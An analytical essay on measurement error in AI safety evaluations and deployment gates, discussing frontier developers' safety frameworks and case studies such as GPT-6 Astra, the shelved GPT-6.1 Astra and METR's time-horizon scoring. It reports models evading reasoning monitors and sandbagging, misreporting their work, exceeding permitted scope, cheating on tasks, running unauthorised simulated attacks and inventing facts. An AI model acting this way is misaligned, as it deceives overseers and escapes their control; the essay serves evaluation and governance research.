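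A third kind of gate treats a model as dangerous unless the developer's evidence rules that out. On the same test, a score of 47 is below the threshold of 50, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true score is about 52, so the developer can't rule the danger out. It would need a score of about 45 or less. If the gate instead required proof that the model is dangerous, the score would have to be about 55 or more. For scores between about 45 and 55, the decision depends on whether the gate requires proof that the model is dangerous or proof that it isn't.

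Halving the SEM narrows that range to 47.5–52.5. A noisy test therefore makes release harder under a rule-out gate, which gives a developer that wants to release its model a reason to measure more precisely. The same noise helps the developer if someone has to prove that the model is dangerous.

Lastly, a score can be one input to a judgment. Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses how AI developers could adopt the method from safety-critical industries, and sketches a safety case covering help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. How much harm an imprecise score does in a safety case depends on how much other evidence supports the same claim. This harm is hard to calculate, and a developer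 may not find out which score mattered most until somebody challenges the conclusion.

### What the three frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines these levels mostly in words. One definition of Critical self-improvement includes a number (AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024), but it describes the pace of research rather than a test score.

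OpenAI's automated tests have "indicator thresholds". A result above one suggests that a model may have reached a given level, and experts then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

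Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and the protections against them. The policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers, giving them access and deciding what their reviews contain. According to the policy's change log, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review and approves the reviewers. A reviewer can notice from a Risk Report that a test was too small, but measuring how much the scores vary requires running the tests again.

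In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google describes "critical capability levels" in words and uses early-warning evaluations to find out whether a model is getting close to one. Earlier versions set an alert threshold for these evaluations to flag a model before it could reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. The threshold was in effect a guard band that allowed for progress between tests as well as measurement error. Google DeepMind (2025) says it combines these evaluations with a wider analysis and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

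| | Form of the thresholds | Who decides | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities in words, with indicator thresholds on tests | Leadership, advised by an internal group | Outside evaluators, where available and feasible |
| Anthropic | Capabilities in words | Anthropic, through its Risk Reports | Review of some Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities in words, with early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies | Limited |

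The last entry is based on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that supports several of the changes but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment.

None of the three is known to set a maximum SEM, a minimum reliability or a required number of repetitions. Other developers' policies don't seem to set these either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found accountability provisions in the policies of 12 developers. Nine of the policies covered how often to evaluate a model, and seven covered elicitation.

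The lack of a required level of confidence is arguably a bigger problem than the lack of a coefficient. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. The objection seems right. A list of required safeguards shows what a developer will build, but not how likely the safeguards are to work, which the cost rule needs, or how likely they must be to work before release.

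### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI applied a rule-out gate to GPT-6 Astra before it had finished testing the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement included no scores or intervals. OpenAI then extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

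Acting on preliminary evidence was sensible here because OpenAI could lift a pause within days if later tests were reassuring, but it could not undo an attack by a model that had escaped its controls.

The final designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

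Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also worried that Astra had seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this benchmark, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

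A benchmark of 20 tasks gives an imprecise score. If a model succeeds at half of them, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, even if we treat the tasks as a random sample of flaws in V8. The score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other software.

But the Critical designation hardly depended on that percentage. In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a protected browser, escaped the browser's confinement and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. One working attack of this kind proves that the model can do it, so repeated trials would only be needed to measure how often it succeeds.

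The word "many" in the first condition requires judgment. The announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, and someone could argue that two targets aren't many, though OpenAI says that the investigation "all together" led to its conclusion. That objection matters little for a decision to add safeguards, but two targets would be far too few to support the opposite conclusion. If Astra had failed against both, it might still have succeeded against others or with better tools.

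### From a capability level to a release

The Critical designation meant that OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards for Astra were good enough. It didn't block the release, which began on 3 September.

OpenAI's evidence about misuse included attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI gave no minimum refusal rate, so these rates informed a judgment about deployment. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. This isn't an estimate of the product's failure rate, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. But it shows why a refusal rate can't be used alone to measure the safety of the whole system.

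In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The announcement's text doesn't give the number of tests. Zero in 30 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to 1%. Either number would be enough to show convincingly that Astra does this less often than Sol, but 30 tests would be too few to show that Astra does it rarely.

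OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a larger comparison, a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. The reliability of that difference depends more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. If flags occur independently, counts of 100 and 50 would differ by about four standard errors, while counts of 10 and 5 would differ by about 1.3, which could easily be chance.

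The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less favourable result. It found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

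Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests and more dangerous in AISI's, and both results can be correct. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and task, and repeating either test would only make the disagreement clearer. OpenAI could reasonably claim that Astra is better aligned on average across OpenAI's own tests, but AISI's result should count for more in a gate meant to prevent one particular kind of attack.

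OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at hiding things from monitors that read its written reasoning. When told to underperform, Astra could do so without the monitors detecting it. This makes low scores less reliable in other categories, where OpenAI needs to rule a danger out. The finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity is unaffected, because a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming.

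OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, has sections on outside alignment evaluations by AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. In a change log, OpenAI (2026) notes that it updated some of its own alignment evaluations after the launch and added Astra's results on the new versions on 22 September. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra has to use results from the same version of the test.

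### Two thresholds for one model

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats one threshold for chemical and biological weapons as reached and the next as not reached.

Finding that a model hasn't reached the higher threshold takes stronger evidence than finding that it has reached the lower one. If Anthropic is wrong about the lower threshold, it has applied safeguards the model didn't need, and some researchers get refusals they shouldn't. If it is wrong about the higher one, it releases the model without the protection its capability calls for. A developer can therefore reasonably treat the lower threshold as reached on weak evidence, but to rule out the higher one, it needs tests that would probably have detected the capability if the model had it.

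A single average score on a biology benchmark would be a poor basis for both findings, even if its overall SEM were small. The benchmark may contain many questions near the lower threshold and few near the higher one. Its conditional SEM would then be largest near the higher threshold, where a mistake is most dangerous.

### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided in late September not to. It has published very little about why. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites the model only as an example of one the company held back because its safety work needed more time. It also says that OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

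The details come from press reports, most of them based on a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

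Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind that decision. The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but Jain said it is hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A combined "quality" score could have risen while the behavior that worried OpenAI got worse, so OpenAI was right to look at persistence and staying within scope separately.

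None of these reports gives a failure rate, an interval or a pass mark. Jain spoke of a bar that the model didn't quite meet, which could just as well mean a judgment as a pass mark. The comparison with the predecessor suggests a third possibility, that a new model must do no worse than the last one. In that case, the error in both models' scores matters.

The next release makes it harder to work out where OpenAI sets the bar for release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the problems reported for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have released the new models because the decline was smaller this time, because it judged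 this form of it less serious, or because the new safeguards made up for it. Outsiders can't tell without figures for the shelved model.

A claim that two models "performed similarly" also needs a standard error. If each model misbehaves in about 10% of 100 test cases, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 8 percentage points, so one could misbehave nearly twice as often as the other without the test showing it. With 1,000 cases each, the margin is 2.6 points.

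OpenAI designated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement; Sol did not reach that level. The system card lists the evaluations behind these findings separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which scores were meant to count.

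The finding that neither model is Critical in biology again rules out a level of capability. Mowshowitz notes that scores dropped slightly on the tests for the High level and that the models made a little progress on the tests for the Critical level. He doubts that either model is Critical but isn't confident, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. A small drop could be noise, deliberate underperformance or a real change, and more runs would reduce only the noise.

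### One model with three results

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours.

Sol sometimes cheated on the tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

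The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. If a gate required stricter safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, whether Sol needed them would depend on the scoring rule. More runs would reduce the random error around each figure but would not remove the gap between them, because each scoring rule defines a different true score.

The right way to score a cheating run depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what work a company could hand over to Sol should probably count it as a failure, since the work isn't done. Counting it as a failure is riskier when estimating what the model could do if it stopped cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut may also have been able to finish the task properly. Cheating is also evidence of a different danger, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Anyone who uses this score to decide on deployment should therefore fix the scoring rule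 in advance, or require the model to pass under each plausible rule.

METR's warning is useful to a decision-maker because a developer who had only the figure of 11.3 hours and a narrow interval around it would have been much too confident.

### What public rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI models (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is right for the test conditions), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. It also calls for independent outside evaluators to take part, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find qualified ones.

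The code's closest equivalent to a rule about measurement error is its requirement that developers include a safety margin when deciding whether to accept a risk. The margin must allow for the limits of their assessments, such as weak elicitation, and for later gains in capability. It is in effect a guard band that covers systematic error as well as noise. But the code does not specify the margin's size or how to calculate it, so two developers with the same test results could choose very different margins.

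California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company believes it meets the California law and the EU code, though a regulator might disagree. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own decisions.

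No known public rule, including laws that require outside audits, sets a minimum reliability coefficient, a maximum SEM or a required number of repetitions for these evaluations. An audit wouldn't necessarily make up for this. If a developer's framework allows a decision based on 20 tasks and one run, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed it. Caban has proposed a minimum of .80 for deployment, but this applies to agreement between scorers.

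OpenAI has suggested a more numerical approach for the whole industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the closest thing to an IQ score for models, and would combine it with other tests. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models' behavior well enough.

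Perplexity would be a reliable measure. A developer can calculate it over many millions of words, so the random error is tiny, and the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It would still depend on which text the developers agreed to use, and a model could improve its score by training on similar text. More importantly, nobody has shown which level of perplexity makes a model dangerous, and OpenAI itself accepts that such measures don't guarantee control. Safety would have to depend mostly on the requirement to prove that monitoring works, and that proof depends on the kind of test in which Astra, when told to, could underperform without the monitors noticing.

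## Does a deployment gate need a higher standard than a research comparison?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to require any minimum precision for the scores they use at a deployment gate. The argument that they should demand more of these scores than researchers do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In research, measurement errors average out over many cases. At a gate, they fall on one.
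2. A wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong research finding, and it can be harder to undo.
3. The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more precise a score should be.
4. So a gate needs more precision than a research comparison.

The American testing associations accept the third premise. Caban defends a version of the conclusion. He wants scorers to agree more closely when their scores decide a deployment than when they serve exploratory work. He also proposes a rule for whole evaluations of AI agents, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. These describe how well the tasks represent the quality of interest, how closely simulated users match real ones, and how well the scorers agree with an independent standard. If the product is .50 or less, he thinks nobody should base an important deployment decision on the score without independent validation. For example, an evaluation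 that loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third keeps .70 × .80 × .75, or .42, so it would need independent validation before it could support such a decision. Caban presents the multiplication as a heuristic, and it assumes that the three losses are unrelated.

### A model can take the same test thousands of times

The premise that errors fall on one case applies less to AI models than to people. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, without fatigue or memory of earlier runs affecting the results. At a deployment gate, the developer can therefore average over the model's attempts instead of over people.

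Repeating the same tasks removes only some of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Suppose a model passes half of all tasks on average, and its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. One run of 100 tasks then has a standard error of 5 points, with 4 from prediction noise and 3 from data noise (4² + 3² = 5²). Running the same tasks 100 times cuts the prediction noise to 0.4 points, but the standard error is still just over 3. If the developer used those 10,000 attempts on 10,000 different tasks, the standard error would drop to 0.5 points.

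Even then, the score contains error from any condition the developer didn't vary, such as the scaffold, the scorer or the source of the tasks. Hardy and colleagues note that a system can give repeatable results in one scaffold even if its rank depends heavily on which scaffold is used.

Models are also harder to test than people because test questions often leak into training data, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Every copy of the model then has the same unfair advantage. A developer that wrongly approves a model can also put more people at risk than a medical board that wrongly passes one doctor, because every copy released has the same flaw.

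A board that examines 10,000 candidates a year can also predict fairly well how many mistakes it will make. A developer that makes five release decisions a year, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake, and its correct decisions don't make up for a wrong one.

### When research compares two named models

Researchers also average less than the first premise implies. Many AI papers compare two named models, which are individual cases rather than groups. Whether such a comparison is more or less precise than a single score depends on which errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

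A researcher might give 30 models a safety test before and after extra training to find out which improved most. The formula behind Kelley's stricter minimums for differences applies here too. Suppose the scores have variance V and reliability r on both occasions, and the two sets of scores correlate at c. Because the errors are unrelated, the true differences have variance 2rV − 2cV and the observed differences have variance 2V − 2cV. The reliability of the differences is the first variance divided by the second, which is (r − c) / (1 − c).

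If each score has a reliability (r) of .90 and the two scores correlate (c) at .80, the reliability of the improvements is only .50. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) gives the formula for two scores with unequal reliabilities as (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c), and adds that low reliability is most severe when c is close to r₁ and r₂. Difference scores can still be usable when the true change varies from case to case.

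With a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of one model's improvement is 4.5 points, so its 95% margin is nearly plus or minus 9 points. The average improvement of the 30 models has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The researcher can say with some confidence whether the training worked in general, but not which model gained most from it.

Low reliability here doesn't prove that the test is bad. If all the models improve by almost the same amount, there is hardly any true difference to rank, and *Beyond classical metrics* explains that the coefficient can then be close to zero even for a perfect measure. Hedge and colleagues describe the same effect in psychology experiments. Researchers subtract a person's baseline score because they expect it to correlate strongly with the other score, and this removes much of the variation between people that a study of individuals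 needs.

Now suppose the researcher has only two models and gives both the same 400 tasks. The correlation is now between the two models' results across tasks, and it is high if they find the same tasks hard. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance) / number of tasks

If both models pass about half the tasks and their results correlate at .80, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing would give 3.5 points, because that calculation counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

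A correlation of .80 therefore hurts the first researcher, because subtracting the "before" scores removes stable differences between models but leaves the measurement error. It helps the second, because subtracting one model's results from the other's, task by task, removes noise from differences in task difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that pairing reduces the standard error only if the correlation is positive.

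Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A gate with a fixed limit scores only one model, so it can't reduce the standard error by pairing two models' results on the same tasks. One model's score on the 400 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the developer would need 1,000 tasks to match the 1.6 points of the paired comparison. This is a reason to use more tasks at a gate than in a research comparison, even if a mistake at the gate is no worse than a mistake in research.

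Judges are also more reliable when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. When Anand had current judges score single answers, one judge's reliability could reach at most .80 to .93 with unlimited questions, depending on the question set. When the judge chose the better of two answers, the limit was .986. The judge also favoured whichever system came first, by 8.6 percentage points, so the evaluator has to run both orders. But knowing which of two answers is better doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

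A precise comparison of two models can still be weak evidence about how they were trained. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a difference between two scores from a difference between the methods behind them. If a developer trains one model with a new safety method and one without it, the gap between their scores may partly reflect luck in those two training runs. To show that the method works, researchers need to train several models each way, however small the error in each score.

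### How bad a wrong approval is

The second premise is strongest for published weights, which a developer can't recall. It also holds to some extent for hosted models, since withdrawing a model doesn't undo a cyberattack or make a user forget how to build a weapon.

Developers can limit the damage by releasing a model to a small group first. This works best for common problems. A first stage of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in a million conversations. That harm would then occur about 100 times in the next 100 million conversations.

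Wrong research findings can also do a lot of harm. Suppose a study wrongly concludes that a training method stops models from helping with weapons, and ten developers adopt the method. The mistake affects ten deployment decisions, and the developers may test less because they trust the study. Other researchers might catch the error by repeating the study, but they would have to do so before the method spreads. It would make more sense to base the standard on what people will do with a result than on whether it comes from a research comparison or a deployment gate.

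Blocking a useful model has drawbacks too. Kapoor and colleagues mention that Anthropic used AI agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, mainly to get them fixed. Blocking a model with this ability keeps it from attackers, but also from the people who repair software. And if the new model would have replaced a less safe one, blocking it leaves people using the less safe one.

The argument also depends on the cost of wrong blocks, which the second premise leaves out, because a guard band can limit false approvals even when the test is noisy. Raising both costs by the same factor makes more testing worthwhile but leaves the guard band the same size in SEMs, since that size is determined by the ratio between the costs. If both kinds of mistake cost ten times as much as in the earlier example, halving the SEM would be worth about $23 million instead of $2.3 million.

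### Deciding safely with imprecise scores

This supports the third premise if everything else is equal. But a developer can sometimes make a safe decision with a crude score.

One such case is a model far from the limit. Suppose a score of 50 on a test of a dangerous capability means a model is dangerous. A model that scores 20 on a test with an SEM of 6 points is five SEMs below the limit, while one that scores 47 on a test with an SEM of 1 point is only three below, so the result is clearer on the less precise test.

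Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older version of its policy, since rewritten, which allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The phrase doesn't specify how far is enough. Distance also doesn't protect against a systematic error larger than that distance, such as when a model that could score 60 deliberately scores 20.

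Several independent sources of evidence can also replace one precise score. Many medical schools and other health programmes use programmatic assessment, in which no single test or observation decides whether a student passes. *On the issue of costs in programmatic assessment* describes a committee that decides about promotion or graduation once it has enough data points, with more needed for bigger decisions. *Where the rubber meets the road* adds that the evidence should come from a variety of methods. According to *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?*, the approach's architect, Cees van der Vleuten, compares each assessment to a pixel, which may be misleading on its own but forms part of a clear picture.

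Supporters of this approach accept that serious decisions need more evidence, but they don't require any one score to be precise. The arithmetic supports this if the sources are independent. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model is five times as likely as an unsafe one to get a clean result on each evaluation. One clean result lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 17%, a second to 3.8%, and a third to 0.8%. If the developer regards a false approval as 20 times as bad as a false block, it can accept a chance of up to 4.8%, so two clean results would be enough.

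But if the second evaluation uses the same judge with the same blind spot, the chance may stay close to 17%. Independence is probably easier to achieve with medical students, because many supervisors watch them do real work over several years. Before release, a developer has mostly test results, often from tests it built itself.

### Realistic tests and repeatable tests

A strict precision requirement could also lead developers to choose worse tests. Short tasks with fixed answers give repeatable scores, but they may have little in common with what the model will do after release. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI agents can do. Developers can train models to do well on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, which can inflate their scores. A capable agent may also fail because it hits a usage limit or a CAPTCHA.

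They recommend supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a small number of long, realistic tasks and researchers read its logs closely. A human may step in if the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The attempt cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for the review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

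An SEM can't be calculated from one run of one task. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. But a single success is still evidence of ability, because an agent with a true success rate below 5% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding. A single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. One realistic trial can therefore justify adding safeguards, but it can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

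Suppose a narrow benchmark has an SEM of 1 point and a systematic error of 6, while a realistic test has an SEM of 4 and a systematic error of 1. The typical total error is √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1 points, for the benchmark and √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 points, for the realistic test. A gate that required an SEM of at most 2 would force the developer to use the benchmark, even though it is less accurate.

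Defenders of a strict requirement can answer that a developer can measure the SEM but usually doesn't know the systematic error. If realism were an acceptable excuse, a developer could defend any noisy test by calling it realistic. Realism still matters even though it is harder to measure, but this is a good reason to ask for evidence of it, such as results showing that the test predicted problems that appeared after earlier models were released.

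Educational researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s, after Pamela Moss asked in an article whether there can be validity without reliability. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that this is possible if reliability means only particular coefficients, but not if it means credible evidence for the conclusion. By his broader definition, the App Store experiment doesn't need a coefficient, but readers need to know how much of the work the agent did itself. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators document every human intervention and publish the logs.

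### What "more precision" would mean

The conclusion that a gate needs more precision is still ambiguous, because "more precision" could refer to at least three requirements.

| Meaning | Example of a requirement | Support from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reliability coefficient | At least .95 across a named set of models | None |
| A smaller error at the limit | An SEM of at most 1.4 points at a score of 80 | Strong if the model may be near the limit and both mistakes are costly |
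| More kinds of error examined | Results from several scaffolds, judges and sources of tasks | Strong if the approval covers conditions that the developer didn't fix in advance |

The premises concern the harm from a wrong decision about one model. They don't support requiring a larger reliability coefficient, because a coefficient also depends on how much other models differ. Researchers often have more use for a larger coefficient. For example, if the true correlation between capability and safety is .50, a safety benchmark with a reliability of .44 will lower the observed correlation to about .33, even if researchers measure capability perfectly.

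A high coefficient can also give false reassurance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is about a different kind of reliability, how consistently an agent behaves, but its warnings apply here too. Developers can game a reliability measure, and an agent can behave consistently while pursuing goals its users don't share. The paper describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

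The argument for examining more kinds of error is the strongest of the three, because it depends less on how bad a mistake would be. Errors that shift every model's score equally cancel out when models are compared with each other, but not when a score is compared with a fixed limit, so the developer has to find out how lenient the judge is and how much the scaffold affects the score. Researchers who make broad claims about a training method also have to examine more sources of error, but for them the most important one is the choice of models.

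A gate does not always need more precision than a research comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models released in April 2026 that illustrate this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts on a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity.

Here the research comparison needs more precision than the deployment gate. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 6% to 51%. But two successes are enough to show that the model can succeed, which is a sensible reason to add safeguards. The same data are much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this test, because two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. The claim may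 still be right, given Mythos Preview's other results, such as finding a previously unknown flaw without human help.

The paper also reports that the result for Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. A more precise score would have triggered nothing either.

### When no available test is good enough

A demanding standard will sometimes exclude every available test. Caban applied his three-part rule to five configurations of well-known agent benchmarks and couldn't calculate the product for any of them. Four used a fixed scoring rule, for which agreement between scorers is undefined, and nobody had published a comparison with human scorers for the fifth. Under his rule, a developer shouldn't rely on such scores alone, but it still has to decide whether to release the model.

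One option is to block the model until a good enough test exists. This puts the burden on the developer, who chooses when to release and is usually best placed to pay for better tests. Blocking also makes sense when the harm would be irreversible. But a strict rule would block harmless models along with dangerous ones, possibly for years if the quality being tested is hard to define. It would also give developers a strong incentive to press for a looser standard.

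The opposite default is to approve a model unless a good test shows it is dangerous. The downsides of delay are certain, while the danger may be speculative, and many new models differ only slightly from ones already in use. But this default rewards developers for not building tests. It would also be most permissive about new capabilities, which are the least likely to have good tests.

Either default requires the developer to estimate the risk. Without a usable test, it has to rely on its prior beliefs, based for example on the record of similar models. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, the cost rule favours blocking when a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false block, and approving when it is 5 times as bad.

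Restricted release is a third option. After classifying GPT-5.5 as High, OpenAI added safeguards and started a Trusted Access program instead of blocking the model, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A restriction reduces the harm if the model turns out to be unsafe, and loses less of the model's benefit than a block would if it turns out to be safe.

Suppose that, measured in false blocks, the general release of an unsafe model costs 20 and its restricted release costs 4. Restricting a safe model costs 0.3, because some people who would have benefited can't use it. The expected costs are then:

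| Chance that the model is unsafe | General release | Restricted release | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 5.00 | 1.23 | 0.75 |

With these costs, restricted release is the best choice when the chance is between about 1.8% and 15%. Two experts who put it at 3% and 12% would disagree if the only options were general release and blocking the model, but both should accept a restricted release. A developer with this option can therefore use a less precise evaluation.

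Restricted access isn't available for published weights, and its value depends on how well it works. Approved users may misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. The developer also has to decide who deserves access, and could exclude small organisations that need the model for defence. If restriction only halved the harm from an unsafe model, to 10, it would be the best choice only between about 2.9% and 6.5%, and the two experts would agree on general release or a block no more often than before.
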